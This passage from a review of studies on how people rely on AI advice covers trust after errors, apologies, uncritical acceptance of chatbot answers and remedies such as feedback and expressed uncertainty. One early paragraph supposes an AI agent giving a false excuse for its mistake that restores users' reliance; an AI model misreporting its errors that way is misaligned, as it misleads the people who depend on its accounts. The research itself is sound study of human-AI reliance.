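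*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* found nearly the opposite for voice assistants, which people considered more intelligent and likeable when they accepted the blame. But that study had only 37 participants and measured impressions, and people may like an assistant that accepts blame but still not follow its advice. TU Dortmund reports an experiment with 261 participants in which human-like repair and technical explanations restored stated trust about equally well after a conversational agent failed, but the explanations led to more continued use.

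More reliance after an apology isn't necessarily an improvement. If the system did lack similar images, the excuse is useful because people can be careful with unusual pictures and carry on as before with the rest. But a false excuse might restore just as much reliance. The editor should therefore check her agent's explanation of a mistake and look up a few more claims of the same kind.

One AI system's mistake can also make people trust other systems less. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) describes four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error. The effect seems to come from a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Some generalising is reasonable, since copies of a model share its faults and different models often make the same mistakes. But a reporter who stops using a transcription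 tool because a chatbot invented a court case is probably generalising too far.

People who see several errors may respond too little to the number of errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

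| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value to someone indifferent to risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column assumes that the tool would keep succeeding at the rate participants had seen. On that assumption, its value falls by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants saw only ten attempts, and adjusting for this with Laplace's rule would reduce the expected fall to about 17 cents, still nearly three times the actual fall. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill, but those who had seen the best version of the tool undervalued it most.

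Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complicated ones. Average bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had no human adviser and no group that saw a flawless tool, so it can't show whether people judge AI more harshly than people or whether the first error is especially damaging.

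Other research suggests that an AI system's record has little influence. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, cites work in which evidence of good past performance hardly reduced people's resistance to AI advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, people who had just used ChatGPT's advice judged ChatGPT no more intelligent when its advice had been more accurate. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that a language model's past performance did not affect how persuasive it was about everyday moral dilemmas. Giving absurd reasons may have made the model less persuasive, but giving good reasons made it no more persuasive than giving none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide separately for each response whether to defer to it. An editor who decides this way will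 make little use of her log.

People can trust a human adviser less after an error, even one corrected in time. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. Some advisers missed an invalid course, then corrected the mistake alone or with help from an AI assistant. Every final schedule was valid. Participants put less trust in the advisers who had made the mistake, but they didn't trust the assistant more for catching it. This gives a colleague some reason to hide the corrections his AI tool makes, although an editor could use them to see where he tends to go wrong.

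### When nobody points out the error

Chatbots often give wrong answers with nothing to mark them as wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this with seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Their three main experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants. Most could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

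In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they didn't consult it. When they did consult it, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of an AI system's answers "cognitive surrender".

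The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. People who didn't have the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot also helped people on average. If people behaved the same way regardless of its accuracy, they would solve more puzzles with it than without it as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Most chatbots would easily exceed that on puzzles like these. More worryingly, people's confidence averaged 77 per cent with the chatbot and 65 per cent without it, and those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

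Marcoccia and colleagues made relying on AI a bad choice by using questions that their model nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always say that they didn't know. In the first experiment, people without AI said they didn't know for 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult the model. In a repeat with prepared answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The effect was just as large when the model's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

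Across the experimental groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 per cent, so some of those with AI must have given up correct answers for the model's wrong ones. In the experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them the right answers as they went along. Someone who believes that a chatbot is right three times in four has good reason to answer instead of saying "I don't know". The mistake was that belief, or not asking whether a language model was likely to be right about the colour of a turtle in a little-known film. The chatbot's general record was a poor guide to such questions, which is another case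 of the reference class problem.

### Too harsh and too deferential

The same person can abandon a good tool after one mistake and accept a bad answer from another tool. This seems to depend largely on whether they can see the error. In the experiments on aversion, people found out that the adviser was wrong, but in the film experiments and most of the puzzle experiments they didn't. An editor may therefore distrust an agent that gives her dead links and trust one whose links work but don't support its claims, although the second kind of error is more likely to get into print.

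The teachers could see which answers were correct and still left much of the error in place, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. The kind of task matters too. In the apology experiments, mistakes reduced people's reliance on the AI system more when it judged weights than when it judged attractiveness. People may expect a machine to be right about anything measurable, and so take such a mistake as a sign that it is broken. But this expectation doesn't always lead them to defer less on matters of judgement, since humanities teachers showed clear extra deference to the AI system's harsh grades and science teachers did not.

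Effort helps explain how one person can rely on AI both too little and too much on the same task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to an AI system's predictions, yet worked less hard when the system was confident. For example, if an AI agent gives 3 May as the date of a court ruling with high confidence, an editor who remembers 5 May may rely on the agent too little and stick to her own date. An editor who remembers nothing may not bother to open the ruling, and so perhaps rely on the agent too much.

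In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, one of the researchers said that people in the fact-checking experiment went wrong mainly by overrating their own information, and less by underrating the AI system. If so, showing the editor her agent's accuracy solves only part of the problem, because she also needs to know how often her own memory is right.

### What the remedies changed

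A good remedy should make people accept more correct advice, or reject more wrong advice, without an equal loss in the other rate. Shaw and Nave's experiments allow a comparison of both rates under different conditions. The table covers only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. As with the editor's forty claims, the two rates would add up to 100 for someone who accepted advice without regard to its content.

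| Condition | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 20.2% | 112.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 25.4% | 105.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 27.7% | 95.1 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 20.0% | 107.6 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 42.3% | 134.5 |

Giving people a bonus for each right answer and immediate feedback improved both rates. People still got fewer puzzles right with wrong advice (45.5 per cent) than without the chatbot under the same conditions (64.2 per cent). Because Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, they can't say which helped more. People with a 30-second limit did no better than if they had accepted advice at random. This may be partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The limit's effect on how well people told good advice from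 bad was not statistically reliable.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of payment without feedback, giving people 10 cents for a right answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one. People with access to the model consulted it less when paid and got 14 to 17 per cent of the questions right, compared with 7 to 11 per cent without payment. That was still well below the 27 to 33 per cent that people without AI got right for the same payment. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the payment before every question, the averages imply that people lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI and 3 cents without it, when they could have declined every question and lost nothing.

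Because the model was nearly always wrong, this experiment measures only how well people resist bad advice. A warning that scared everyone into ignoring AI would appear very effective here, even though it would also make them ignore good advice.

An AI system's answers can also express uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and were more accurate themselves. They relied less on the wrong answers, though still too much. Such phrases help only if they appear more often when the system is wrong. Declining to answer could help in the same way. If the model in the film experiments had declined, people would presumably have done about as well as those without AI.

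Explanations have worked less well. In the personnel experiments, they did not offset the harm done by incorrect advice. In the TU Dortmund experiment, they kept people using an agent that had failed. Like the fuller display of used-car advice that Mishra and colleagues tested, explanations seem better at increasing reliance than at helping people rely on the correct advice.

Later work by Dietvorst and colleagues, described in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, found that people are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they have a little control over it. This helps where people reject good advice, but people who are more willing to use an algorithm aren't necessarily better at spotting its errors.

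Answering before seeing the advice might protect the editor from adopting a wrong answer without thinking. It could also make her cling to her own wrong answer, since people who have made an estimate typically move only a third of the way towards advice. She can reduce that risk by writing down her answers to some claims before reading the agent's, then looking up every claim they disagree on. If the agent is right in 18 of 20 disagreements about dates, she should usually accept its date over her memory. If it is right in only 8 of 20 disagreements about what a witness meant, she should go back to the transcript.
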